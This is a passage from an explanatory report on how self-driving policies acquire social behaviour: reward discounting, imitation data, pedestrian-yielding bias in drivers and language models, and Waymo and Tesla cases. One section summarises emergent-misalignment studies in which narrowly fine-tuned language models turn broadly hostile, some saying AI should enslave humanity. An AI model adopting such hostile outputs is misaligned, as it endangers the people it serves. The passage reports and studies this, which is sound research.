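which is true for any p below about 4.8%. A policy that maximised this reward would accept almost a one-in-twenty chance of a crash to save a single second. With a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, the limit would be about 0.5%. Engineers usually choose this number to make training work well, and few of them would think of it as a setting for manners. The trained policy crashed less often than 4.8%, presumably because most gaps are safer than the one in the example. An experiment that varied the discount would be a stricter test of the explanation.

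A policy's behaviour also depends on the partners it trains with. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies against replayed recordings instead of copies of themselves, those policies caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with replayed traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when they met their own copies. Policies can also learn caution without human demonstrations, as the earlier self-play system GIGAFLOW did, although its designers had to tune nine separate reward terms. A car that pushes in may therefore have learned to do so from its demonstrators, but its reward may equally discourage waiting, or it may have practised only with partners that behave exactly as it does.

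The experiment also used more recorded material than the thirty-minute figure suggests. The simulator took its road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. It did this for both the anchored and unanchored policies, so the comparison between them is still fair. But when the simulator had only ten scenes, the policy with the thirty-minute anchor caused collisions in 14% of tests instead of 0.7%, so a developer could not reproduce the result with half an hour of video alone.

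### Who drove the recording car?

Each scene in the Waymo dataset shows many road users, but the anchor copies only the car that made the recording. Cornelisse and colleagues chose this car because its path gives the cleanest data in the scene and because they had no guarantee that the surrounding drivers drove well. The anchor therefore learns the driving behaviour of Waymo's cars rather than that of the local drivers around them.

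A policy trained on the Waymo dataset may not even learn how people drive. Cornelisse and colleagues describe the trajectories as manual driving by an expert. Yet *Motion*, Waymo's documentation page for the dataset, describes the data as an "unlabeled mixture" of manual and autonomous driving. Waymo's *FAQ* warns that the two modes cannot be told apart and that the data is therefore unsuitable for conclusions about how any real vehicle behaves. *PAVE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of driving data, also lists the dataset as a mixture of the two.

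Some of the "human data" may therefore be the output of Waymo's own software, including any courtesy or timidity its engineers gave it. The clips aren't labelled, so nobody outside the company can tell how much. The main comparison still holds, because only one of the two policies used the recordings, but the claim that the anchored policy learned human conventions is weaker. If software was driving much of the time, the policy learned that software's social orientation, and neither the policy's developers nor the people who share the road with it would know.

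The half hour also came from recordings selected for interaction between road users. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) explain in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* that they searched a far larger body of recordings for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters. A random half hour from a commuter's dashcam would probably contain much less interaction. However, the encounter that led to a clip being selected may be between two road users other than the recording car, and Cornelisse and colleagues note that in many scenes the recording car never has to coordinate with anyone.

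### A crossing game with live partners

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested policies on people who could react. In their computer game, one player is a pedestrian and the other is a car, their paths cross, and each controls only their own speed. Each player starts with 50 points, loses some for time spent speeding up or slowing down, and gains 50 for crossing first. A collision sets the car's score to −100 and the pedestrian's to −150. In the first part of the study, 96 people played 3,456 games against one another.

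Five language models then took over from a human player for two seconds at each of 6,924 moments in these recorded games. Their prompt described the task neutrally and gave no advice on how to treat the other player. Compared with the people they replaced, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick raised the estimated collision risk without being more likely to cross first. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite raised both the risk and its chance of crossing first, and GPT-5.4-Mini lowered both. All five had the same prompt, so the differences come from the models, but the experiment can't separate the effect of their training data from that of everything else in how they were built.

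By comparing good games with bad ones, Yang and colleagues found three regularities:

- In good games, it was clear early on who would go first.
- One player pressed ahead while the other gave way, so that their two SVO angles added up to about 90 degrees.
- The player who started closer or faster usually went first.

They wrote these norms into a prompt for DeepSeek and trained a small, fast policy to copy the resulting decisions. They trained three more policies the same way, using the neutral prompt and two others. Twenty-four new people then played 72 games each against the four policies. With the norms, the combined score of the person and the policy was nearly four times as high as with the neutral prompt, and 43% higher than when two people played each other.

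Caution alone produces most of the norms' 43% gain over human pairs, because the game penalises collisions so heavily. Another prompt simply told the model to put avoiding a collision ahead of crossing first. The norms beat that prompt by 12%, so it must have beaten human pairs by about 28%. On a real road, where hesitating delays the drivers behind, caution might do less well.

Yang and colleagues also tested filtering by training four policies to imitate the human players: one on only the best games, two on progressively wider selections, and one on everything, including the collisions. They then had these and the four prompt-based policies play one another, with 1,000 games for each pairing and assignment of roles. The policy trained on only the best games did worse than the other three imitators. They attribute this to its training data containing no examples of recovery from a bad start,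 such as both players accelerating at once. Its training set was also smaller, which could account for some of the difference. The result raises doubts about training only on exemplary driving, as Tesla did with its "five-star" clips, and about Hagendorff's proposal to learn only from the most competent people.

Reinforcement learning in the same game again produced a hasty policy. Yang and colleagues took a policy that had learned from the human games and trained it further on its own score. Its estimated collision probability settled at about 0.15, and the two players' angles added up to 75 degrees, which means both tended to press ahead. With extra reward terms for the norms, the collision probability fell to about 0.05 and the sum rose to about 90 degrees. Yang and colleagues calculated these angles from speed and progress, so the angles are not comparable with questionnaire scores. The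 policy trained only on its own score still earned a fairly high score, but largely at the other player's expense.

That policy started from human data but still became pushy. In spiced self-play, the penalty pulls the policy back towards the recordings throughout training. This may be why thirty minutes was enough there, but that is only a guess because the two experiments differ in many other ways. If the guess is right, a developer who clones human driving and then applies reinforcement learning, as companies usually do, can't count on the cloned social behaviour lasting.

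The haste is the result most likely to apply to real cars, because it appeared in two quite different simulations whose rewards had little in common beyond favouring the agent's own success. How much the norms helped depends on the game's scoring, so the same gain shouldn't be expected on a road. When policies played against copies of themselves, those without the third norm scored worse, because two identical players had no rule for which should go first. This could matter for large fleets.

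### Narrow data, wide effects

In these experiments, data about driving or crossing changed how a policy drove or crossed, but in language models a small dataset can change behaviour well beyond the dataset's subject. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on examples of computer code with security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*. In some cases, it answered that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

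In the control condition, the user in the training examples deliberately asked for insecure code, and the effect did not appear, as a referee notes in the journal's *Peer Review File*. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. Slipping security holes into the work of someone who hasn't asked for them is a kind of betrayal, unlike supplying them on request, and the model seems to have generalised from that difference.

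Later work has confirmed the effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the change came from the bad answers rather than the topic or the extra training. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, but Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of those differences may be chance.

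Changing the training data can have a large effect that is hard to undo. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty afterwards only lowered the rate to 20–25%.

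What a model learned before fine-tuning seems to explain part of the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning how badly it would do on particular questions afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test, which blocked a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to a kind of character. With these directions blocked during fine-tuning, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers. On this account, the narrow data strengthens a bad character that the model already contains. Domingues and colleagues still regard the question as open because each rival explanation rests on different models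 and datasets.

A policy like the one from spiced self-play lacks most of what that mechanism depends on. It has 650,000 parameters and has never processed a sentence, so it has not learned a stock of characters from human writing. Training it on drivers who roll through stop signs would probably teach it to roll through stop signs, and perhaps to hurry in similar places, but there is no reason to expect it to become generally hostile.

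A planner built on a vision-language model differs because it does start from such a stock. We don't know whether a few thousand clips of selfish driving could make it less considerate in unrelated situations, and none of these experiments involved a driving model. Researchers could test this with matched controls like those of Domingues and colleagues, by fine-tuning two copies of the planner on the same junctions, one with rolling stops and one with full stops, and comparing how the two treat a pedestrian where there is no stop sign.

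## Do driving models copy human bias about whom to stop for?

Human drivers stop more readily for some pedestrians than for others, so a policy trained to copy them could learn the same bias. The most detailed record of these differences is *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, for which Haddad, Podnar and colleagues filmed two intersections in Austin, Texas, day and night for 54 days in 2024 (almost 1,300 hours). Research assistants logged 20,995 crossings from the video, including 3,124 in which a pedestrian and a driver interacted. They noted each pedestrian's apparent gender, age and skin tone, and whether the person looked homeless, judging by signs such as a shopping cart or several bags.

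Drivers failed to yield in 13.3% of the 2,767 encounters with complete records, but the rate depended on who was crossing. The right-hand column below gives the relative increase after adjusting for the other recorded factors, including whether the pedestrian was crossing illegally.

| Comparison | Drivers failed to yield | Adjusted increase |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 14.0% and 12.0% | 21.9% |
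| Brown and white pedestrians | 16.2% and 12.5% | 22.1% |
| Black and white pedestrians | 16.9% and 12.5% | 22.1% |
| Over 40 and aged 18 to 40 | 23.2% and 11.5% | 84.7% |
| Visibly homeless and others | 39.7% and 12.7% | 112.6% |

The evidence is stronger for some of these rows than for others. The estimates for gender and skin tone are only about two standard errors from zero, and Haddad and colleagues tried many versions of the model before choosing this one, which makes borderline results less trustworthy. The estimates for age and homelessness are much further from zero, although the one for homelessness is based on just 58 encounters, and the driver failed to yield in 23 of them. Haddad and colleagues suggest that drivers lose patience with people who walk slowly, so the age gap may have little to do with prejudice.

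### Earlier crosswalk experiments

The Austin pedestrians chose how to cross, so some of the gaps could come from behaviour that the assistants didn't record, such as gestures or exact walking speed. Earlier American experiments dealt with this by sending trained pedestrians to a crosswalk. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) had three Black and three white men in their twenties, dressed in identical grey shirts and khaki trousers, take turns at a crosswalk in Portland, Oregon. On average, 2.02 cars passed a Black man before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for a white man, and the Black men waited 32% longer (9.8 seconds against 7.4).

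The first car to arrive stopped for the white men 55.6% of the time and for the Black men 48.8% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance in 88 crossings. The gap was larger among later cars, after the first had failed to stop, and Goddard and colleagues think drivers may copy the car ahead. Oregon law doesn't require drivers to stop for pedestrians who are still on the kerb, as these men were, so the experiment measured drivers' courtesy.

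A second round in Portland included women. According to NITC, the research institute that funded the work, the first car stopped more often for women than for men, and more often for white pedestrians than for Black ones. Drivers who stopped for a Black pedestrian were also more likely to stop past the line, in the person's path.

Results elsewhere were less consistent. In *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2016), one Black woman and one white woman crossed repeatedly at two sites in Las Vegas. At the site in a high-income area, cars drove through the crosswalk during 20.6% of the Black woman's crossings and 2.9% of the white woman's. But drivers there yielded slightly more often to the Black woman while the women were waiting on the kerb (55% against 47%), and race made no significant difference at the site in a low-income area. Because only one woman of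 each race took part, the experiment can't separate the effect of race from that of other differences between them.

In a later Las Vegas experiment, drivers yielded to Black pedestrians 25% of the time and to white pedestrians 31% of the time (Streetsblog, 2020). Observers in Milwaukee found a gap of only 2% (Streetsblog, 2018). Many American drivers probably yield less often to Black pedestrians, but the gap varies so much from place to place that no single figure could represent human bias in a dataset.

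### What a cloned policy would learn

Chandra Bhat, who led the Austin project, expects a driverless car trained on the footage to "replicate what we're seeing now". In UT Austin's *Unyielding Bias* (2025), Bhat predicts that the car would yield less to men, people with darker skin and people who look homeless. The team did not test this prediction, because it studied human drivers and did not train a policy.

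The mathematics of behavioural cloning partly supports the idea that driving models copy human bias, because a cloned policy can learn separate yield rates for pedestrians it can tell apart, just as it can for cities. A policy that works from camera images could tell pedestrians apart by skin tone or clothing. A planner that receives only each pedestrian's position and speed could not, but it might still learn to yield less to people who cross illegally. In Austin, 21.1% of visibly homeless pedestrians crossed illegally, against 7.9% of the others, so a planner that learned this would yield less to homeless people without any information about who was homeless.

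A policy that samples its actions would reproduce each recorded gap in stopping rates, but one that always takes the most likely action could treat both groups the same, or always stop for one and never for the other. The table assumes that group membership is the only difference the policy can detect.

| Recorded drivers | How often they yielded | Policy that takes the likeliest action |
|---|---|---|
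| Austin | 60.3% to visibly homeless people, 87.3% to others | Always yields to both |
| Portland, first car only | 48.8% to Black men, 55.6% to white men | Never yields to Black men, always yields to white men |
| Las Vegas, later experiment | 25% to Black pedestrians, 31% to white pedestrians | Never yields to either |

The gap in the Portland row may be due to chance. Training doesn't test for statistical significance, so a policy copies a chance gap as closely as a real one. Every car running that policy would then apply the gap, which could matter under discrimination law even though nobody chose it.

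The Austin row looks reassuring, but it averages over very different situations. The statistical model of Haddad and colleagues gives the probability that a driver fails to yield as 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is a sum of terms for the pedestrian and the setting. For a white man over 40 who is crossing alone and illegally in the afternoon,

s = −2.384 + 0.238 (male) + 0.760 (over 40) + 1.210 (illegal crossing) = −0.176

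which is a probability of 46%. For a Black or Brown man in the same situation, the model adds 0.244, and the probability rises to 52%. A policy that had learned these probabilities and always took the likeliest action would yield to the white man and not to the other. In practice, a separate collision check would probably stop the car before it hit anyone. The figures are also uncertain enough that the tipping point could fall elsewhere, but a modest average bias can become an absolute one wherever drivers are nearly evenly split.

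### Asking language models whether to stop

The direct evidence about models concerns a different kind of system, general-purpose language models and vision-language models. Some developers want these models to guide a car's decisions because they bring common sense to situations that driving data barely covers. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, FairYield, that tests whether these models stop more readily for some people than for others.

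Yoldas and colleagues used text for their "all else being equal" test. They picked 3,346 street images in which a single pedestrian close to the car was about to cross, and had a vision-language model describe each scene in at most five sentences. They deleted every mention of the pedestrian's gender and dropped descriptions that gave away the need to stop, which left 3,157 scenarios. They then made copies of each scenario that differed only in the trait or combination of traits added, such as "female", "Muslim" or "wheelchair user", and ran them through four language models. They took the answer to which a model gave the higher probability as its decision.

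| Model | Typical stop rate | Examples of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (8 billion parameters) | about 70% | 61% for women, 92% with no gender given, 10% for people described as paralysed |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | almost 100% | 95% for people described as paralysed, at least 99.6% for every other disability label |
| Mistral (7 billion) | almost 100% | 98% for women, 97% for men |
| GPT-4o (much larger) | almost 100% | slightly lower for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones |

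The small gaps are statistically significant, but with so many scenarios even tiny differences can be. Some of GPT-4o's significant differences are only half a percentage point, or about 16 of 3,157 scenarios. The single-trait labels also allow 168 within-category comparisons per model, and about eight of those would be significant at the 5% level even if the model treated everyone alike. Qwen-3's gaps are far too large to dismiss for these reasons.

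Stop rates are still a crude measure of bias. Because these models, like the likeliest-action policy, act on whichever answer is more probable, a slight preference can produce a huge gap in stop rates if many decisions are close to 50%. A large preference can also leave stop rates unchanged, since a model whose probability of "yes" drops from 99% to 60% for some group would still stop every time. Qwen-3 may therefore be less biased than it looks, and Llama-3.1 more biased. Publishing the average probabilities alongside the decisions would show whether this is the case.

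Photographs that are identical except for the pedestrian are hard to find, so Yoldas and colleagues used a "self-consistency" test. The vision-language model first judges whether the pedestrian intends to cross and whether the car must stop for them to cross safely. If it answers yes to both, the photograph goes into a pool of scenes that should all lead to the same decision. In separate questions, the model then decides whether the car should stop and guesses the pedestrian's gender, skin tone and other traits. If its decisions differ between the groups it identified, the test counts that as bias. GPT-4o refused to guess people's traits, so it could not be tested this way.

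The four models that took part had median stop rates of only 1% (LLaVA-NeXT) to 30% (Qwen-3-VL), although each had already classified stopping as necessary in every one of these scenes. Models this inconsistent are not ready to decide whether to stop for anyone. The models also differed in which group they stopped for more often. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classed as fair-skinned and 0% of those it classed as dark-skinned, whereas SPHINX stopped for 20% of those it classed as Black and 10% of those it classed as white.

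Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the scene itself can influence this test. For example, a dark photograph might make a model both more likely to predict that someone has dark skin and less likely to stop.

### Is the bias inherited?

"Inherit" suggests that the models copy human drivers' biases, in which case both should at least favour the same groups of pedestrians. For disability, the evidence on human drivers comes from two older studies. In a 1992 experiment that Goddard and colleagues cite, drivers yielded more often to pedestrians with a cane. An English study in Haddad and colleagues' review found no difference for people with a wheelchair or walking stick.

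| Trait | Human drivers | Models in FairYield |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Yield less to men in Austin and in most other studies | Qwen-3 stops least for women; Qwen-3-VL and Mistral stop less for men |
| Skin tone or race | Yield less to Black pedestrians in most American studies | Qwen-2.5-VL stops less for dark skin; SPHINX stops more for Black than for white pedestrians |
| Disability | Yield more, or no difference | All four language models stop least for people described as paralysed |

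Some of these results match the human pattern and others reverse it. Qwen-3 has the largest gender gap in the benchmark, and it runs in the opposite direction to the human one. A model that had learned the habits of American drivers would not stop least for women, and it's hard to see why a shared human bias would produce different racial biases in two image models. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the models' biases may not match those of humans, and they leave the causes to future work. Their results show that a description of the pedestrian can change the decision, which is a good reason to test such models before they drive, wherever the bias comes from.

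Human drivers' bias would also reach these models much less directly than in Bhat's prediction. Yoldas and colleagues gave the models no examples of driving, so any human bias would have to come from what the models had already learned from text and images. Those texts and images contain many stereotypes about people, but few of them concern whom to brake for.

The wording may explain part of the result. The scenario says the pedestrian is about to walk across the road, but a model might conclude that a "paralysed" person won't cross. Merely adding a detail also seems to matter, since mentioning a gender lowered Qwen-3's stop rate and raised Mistral's. An irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the pedestrian's jacket, would have been a useful control. However, the effect of adding a detail can't explain the gap between men and women, because both versions mention a gender.

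The models' age and size may also matter. The Mistral model dates from 2023, and Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o from 2024. Every model in the benchmark except GPT-4o has 13 billion parameters or fewer, partly because the model would have to run on board a car. Wording affects a weak model's answers more. But Llama-3.1 has as many parameters as Qwen-3 and treated nearly everyone alike, so size alone doesn't explain why the two differ.

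A developer would normally fine-tune such a model on driving recordings before putting it in a car, which should weaken any bias it started with. If pretraining counts as 50 clips in the simplified formula for pretrained habits given earlier, a thousand clips of drivers who yield equally to everyone would shrink the gap of 31 percentage points (61% versus 92%) to about 1.5 points. Ten such clips would shrink it to about 26 points. If the recorded drivers were biased themselves, the model's gap would move towards theirs.

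### Failing to see and failing to yield

A car can also treat pedestrians unequally because it fails to detect some of them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that the proportion of children they missed was 20.14% higher than that of adults. The overall gaps for gender and skin tone were only 1.19% and 0.44%, although the detectors missed more women than men at night. Better sensors or more training images of the people a detector misses could reduce unequal detection, but neither would correct a policy that detects someone and drives on anyway. Beliveau, Haddad and colleagues blur this distinction in the Austin team's poster when they warn that biased data could lead to "imbalanced detection systems", since footage of drivers who don't yield would mainly affect a policy's decisions.

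### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test whether a policy copies its demonstrators' bias by training the same policy separately on balanced and unbalanced yielding data. A simulator makes this practical because it can change a pedestrian's appearance without changing their movements. In the balanced data, the demonstrator would yield 80% of the time to each of two equally sized groups of pedestrians. In the unbalanced data, it would yield 90% of the time to one group and 70% to the other, which keeps the overall rate at 80%. A third dataset would swap the two groups' rates.

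The researchers would then test each policy on matched pedestrians, recording its probabilities as well as its actions and checking that it detected every pedestrian. They should run the experiment twice, once with a policy trained from scratch and once with one built on a vision-language model. Detecting a gap of 20 percentage points would take about 60 test encounters per group, while detecting one the size of Austin's gap between Black and white pedestrians would take about a thousand.

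If the gap appeared with unbalanced data and reversed when the groups were swapped, the policy would be copying its demonstrators, as Bhat expects. If the policy built on a vision-language model still favoured one group after training on balanced data, but the policy trained from scratch did not, the bias would come from pretraining. Rebalancing the driving data would then not be enough to remove it.

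## When a self-driving car is pushy, is the cause data or design?

Researchers who train their own policy can swap the training data and see what changes, but people who share the road with a commercial self-driving car can only observe its behaviour and sometimes read a statement from its maker. Three cases from public roads show that how much they can infer from this evidence varies a lot.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

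Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco were for years so polite that they would wait for anyone who reached a stop sign at the same moment. By the autumn of 2025, residents were describing pushier driving. One driver followed two Waymos that zigzagged between lanes in a tunnel. Another Waymo started to accelerate when a man on a crosswalk had only just passed in front of it. Bindley also describes a car that set off at the same time as its neighbour at a four-way stop instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling.

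The man on the crosswalk guessed correctly that Waymo had reprogrammed the cars to be more aggressive, so their general pushiness was a design choice. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* gives another of the company's reasons, that an assertive car blends in and is easier to predict.

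Waymo did not necessarily choose everything the residents saw. Ludwick defended one kind of rule-breaking, crossing a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. He would not comment on specific incidents, which in Bindley's article include an illegal U-turn that police witnessed in San Bruno. Waymo also says it designed its cars to come to a full stop, but one resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that only slowed down. If that happened, it is the article's best candidate for an unintended trait, because it goes against the stated design, though a simple error could also explain it.

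Ludwick also does not say how Waymo made the cars more assertive. He mentions regular software updates, but an update can contain a new rule, a new reward or a policy retrained on different recordings. SFist (2025) reported the first signs of the change six months before Bindley, and noted that outsiders did not know how far the software had changed.

The method matters because a company can carry out a design decision by choosing data. Suppose engineers who want a more assertive car add recordings of assertive drivers, and these drivers also tend to signal less. The car would then be assertive by design, but its failure to signal would be an unintended result of the data. There is no public evidence that Waymo did this, but it would fit both Ludwick's statement and the unsignalled lane change.

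A design decision can also become training data later, if recordings of the assertive cars of 2025 end up in a public dataset that does not label which driving was autonomous, as Waymo's current dataset does not.

A complaint filed in March 2026 with the CPUC (2026), the California commission that licenses robotaxi services, lists as an exhibit a January TechCrunch report that the National Transportation Safety Board was investigating Waymo over illegal behaviour around school buses. It seems unlikely that a company would choose such behaviour, but training data is only one possible cause. The cars may have failed to recognise the bus's signals, or the general push for assertiveness may have made them less likely to wait.

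### Tesla in Belgium

The Belgian case is harder because Tesla has not explained it. In July 2026, johanna.be, a group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving over three days and about 400 km. Its findings, which it published in September as johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), were mixed:

- In the Brussels region, the car broke the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested, and its average speed on those stretches was 44 km/h. A pedestrian is almost six times as likely to die in a collision at that speed as at 30 km/h.
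- In residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, it drove too fast in 42% of cases.
- On cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists, it repeatedly tried to overtake them.
- It was generally careful and courteous with pedestrians and cyclists, and often yielded to them.

The policy was mostly courteous at crossings. If it gave little weight to other people in general, it should have been pushy there too, so the cause is more likely to be something specific to speed limits and cycle streets.

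One candidate is a speed margin that Tesla built in. In Europe, the driver can set a "Speed Offset" that lets the car exceed the limit, and a function called "Contextual Max Speed" adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). At the time of the tests, the offset could be as high as 50%. That allows 45 km/h on a 30 km/h street, which is close to the average of 44, so the offset could explain the speeding. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, regards the speeding as a matter of design, and its *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) calls on the EU to reject both functions. But johanna.be's summary does not give the offset that its testers used. According to the summary, average speeds were even higher when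 traffic was flowing freely, so the car probably exceeded 45 km/h in places, which the offset alone would not allow if the car had the right limit.

*Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Tesla's display showed the wrong speed limit in 90% of the 30 km/h zones. In many of them, the camera had read the 30 sign correctly, but something afterwards overrode it and the display showed 50. A car that takes the limit to be 50 can drive at 44 without any allowance for speeding. The cause could be an outdated map, since Tesla's system also uses map data, or software that drops a zone's limit after the next junction. In a long road test in Australia, the University of Queensland (2026) found that the system also struggled with school zones and other limits that apply only at certain times, which a car cannot follow just by reading the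 number on the sign.

The third possible cause is training data from other countries, which best explains the car's behaviour on cycle streets. Landymore quotes johanna.be's finding that the car did not show the correct limit on any of the six it tested. A policy that had rarely encountered a cycle street would treat it as an ordinary street and pass a slow cyclist, as drivers do elsewhere. The Flemish authorities had anticipated this problem. EVWire reports that before approval, Tesla drove three cars about 5,000 km in Flanders over about two weeks, in a trial meant to include bicycle streets. But doing well in the trial would not show that the policy had been trained on such streets, and only Tesla knows how many of them its data contains.

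Foreign data explains the speeding less well. If people in Brussels also drive too fast in 30 km/h zones, the policy would learn to do the same from recordings made there. In a study published in September, Tesla said that its cars do not speed excessively and match the traffic around them, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The policy could have learned this matching from human drivers, but Contextual Max Speed is also designed to do it.

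A recent change lets outsiders test some of this. In early November 2026 the RDW, the Dutch authority that first approved the system in Europe, accepted Tesla's request to cut the maximum offset from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The offset now also returns to zero whenever the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default (凤凰网, 2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*). The RDW concluded that the update would have no unexpected effects on how the car drives and that the existing approval could stand. This suggests that the offset is an explicit setting, separate from what the policy learned.

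Anyone with an updated car could therefore repeat the tests on the same streets with the offset at zero:

- If the margin caused the speeding, the car should now keep to about 30 km/h.
- If the wrong limit caused it, the car should still speed where the display shows 50, but not where it shows 30.
- If the policy learned its pace from human drivers, it may speed even where the display correctly shows 30, unless the software caps its speed at the displayed limit.

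The same error could have more than one cause, so the answer may differ from street to street. Repeating the tests would also be timely, because EU member states may vote on whether to approve the system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions about the Belgian tests. A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry called the software "a learning system" that adapts over time, which fits all three explanations.

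### The rolling stop that Tesla programmed

In October 2020, Tesla sent some of its customers an update that let their cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. Hardly any human drivers stop fully, so an onlooker could easily have concluded that the cars had learned the behaviour from recordings of people.

Tesla had programmed its cars to roll through some stop signs. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, describes a "rolling stop" function with seven conditions. The function had to be enabled in the car's settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. Visibility had to be good, with no relevant moving cars and no pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a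 complete stop.

After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the rolling-stop function with another update. It knew of no crashes the function had caused. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla told owners that later versions would not contain it.

A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, and the regulator again listed failing to stop completely among its examples of unsafe behaviour (Fortune, 2023). If Tesla had removed the old function as promised, it cannot have been the cause. Then, in August 2023, the version that Tesla had trained on human driving rolled over the line during Musk's demonstration. Imitation is the obvious explanation there, though nobody outside Tesla has confirmed it. So the same behaviour probably had at least two different causes in less than three years.

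### Telling the explanations apart

Four tests would help to separate data from design, but the maker holds at least part of the answer to each.

| Test | What a positive result suggests | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour changes right after a software update | The maker changed something, which could be code, reward or data | Outsiders can see the change; **only the maker** knows what the update contained |
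| The behaviour varies with the region where the data was recorded | Data | Outsiders can compare regions; **only the maker** knows where private data came from |
| A setting or rule in the code produces the behaviour | Design | Anyone, if the driver can change the setting; otherwise **only the maker** |
| The behaviour disappears after retraining without the suspect data | Data | **Only the maker** |

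Retraining is the most convincing test, provided that the maker changes only the suspect clips. The maker would have to replace them with the same number of other clips, so that the policy doesn't change merely because it has less data. It would also have to train several copies of each version, because two training runs on identical data can produce somewhat different policies. This would be expensive for a commercial system, and a company that only wants to get rid of the behaviour can often add a rule or a penalty without finding out what caused it.

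Settings are the easiest cause for an outsider to test. In 2021, a Tesla owner could have driven up to the same empty intersection twice, once with the rolling-stop setting on and once with it off, and learned within minutes whether the setting was why the car didn't fully stop.

Human-like driving, by contrast, is very weak evidence about the cause. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds of one explanation over another by the ratio of its probabilities under the two explanations. Suppose an observer starts out thinking data and design equally likely. If a certain human habit would appear in 60% of cars that learned their social behaviour from data and in 50% of cars whose makers designed that behaviour, seeing the habit raises the probability of data only from 50% to about 55%. These numbers are invented, but the two likelihoods should often be close, because makers also have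 reasons to copy people. Waymo wanted its cars to blend in, and Tesla gave its cars a habit that most drivers have.

A local custom appearing in the wrong place would be much stronger evidence that the cause is data. If a car in Las Vegas followed Pittsburgh's custom of letting the first left-turning car go, it is unlikely that a designer would have programmed it to do so. If the behaviour had a 10% chance of appearing through the data and a 0.1% chance of appearing by design, observing it would move even odds to 100 to 1 in favour of data. None of the rude behaviour in San Francisco or Brussels is that distinctive. The overtaking on cycle streets comes closest, but a missing rule would explain it just as well.

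Tesla's silence about Belgium doesn't favour either explanation, because a company might not want to admit that it had built a car to break the limit (if the margin caused the speeding) or that it had not known what the car would learn (if the data did). Of the three cases, the rolling stop is the only one whose exact cause is public, because American recall rules obliged Tesla to describe the defect in writing. Whether a court could obtain the same kind of evidence about a learned habit depends on liability law.

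## How can a trained policy's social orientation be measured?

The most direct way to measure a policy's social orientation is to infer, from its behaviour, the reward weights that would explain it. This is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from behaviour and looking for a reward that the behaviour would maximise.

### Working backwards from behaviour

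Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used IRL to estimate the SVO angles of human drivers, so that a self-driving car could predict who would let it in. Their method has four steps:

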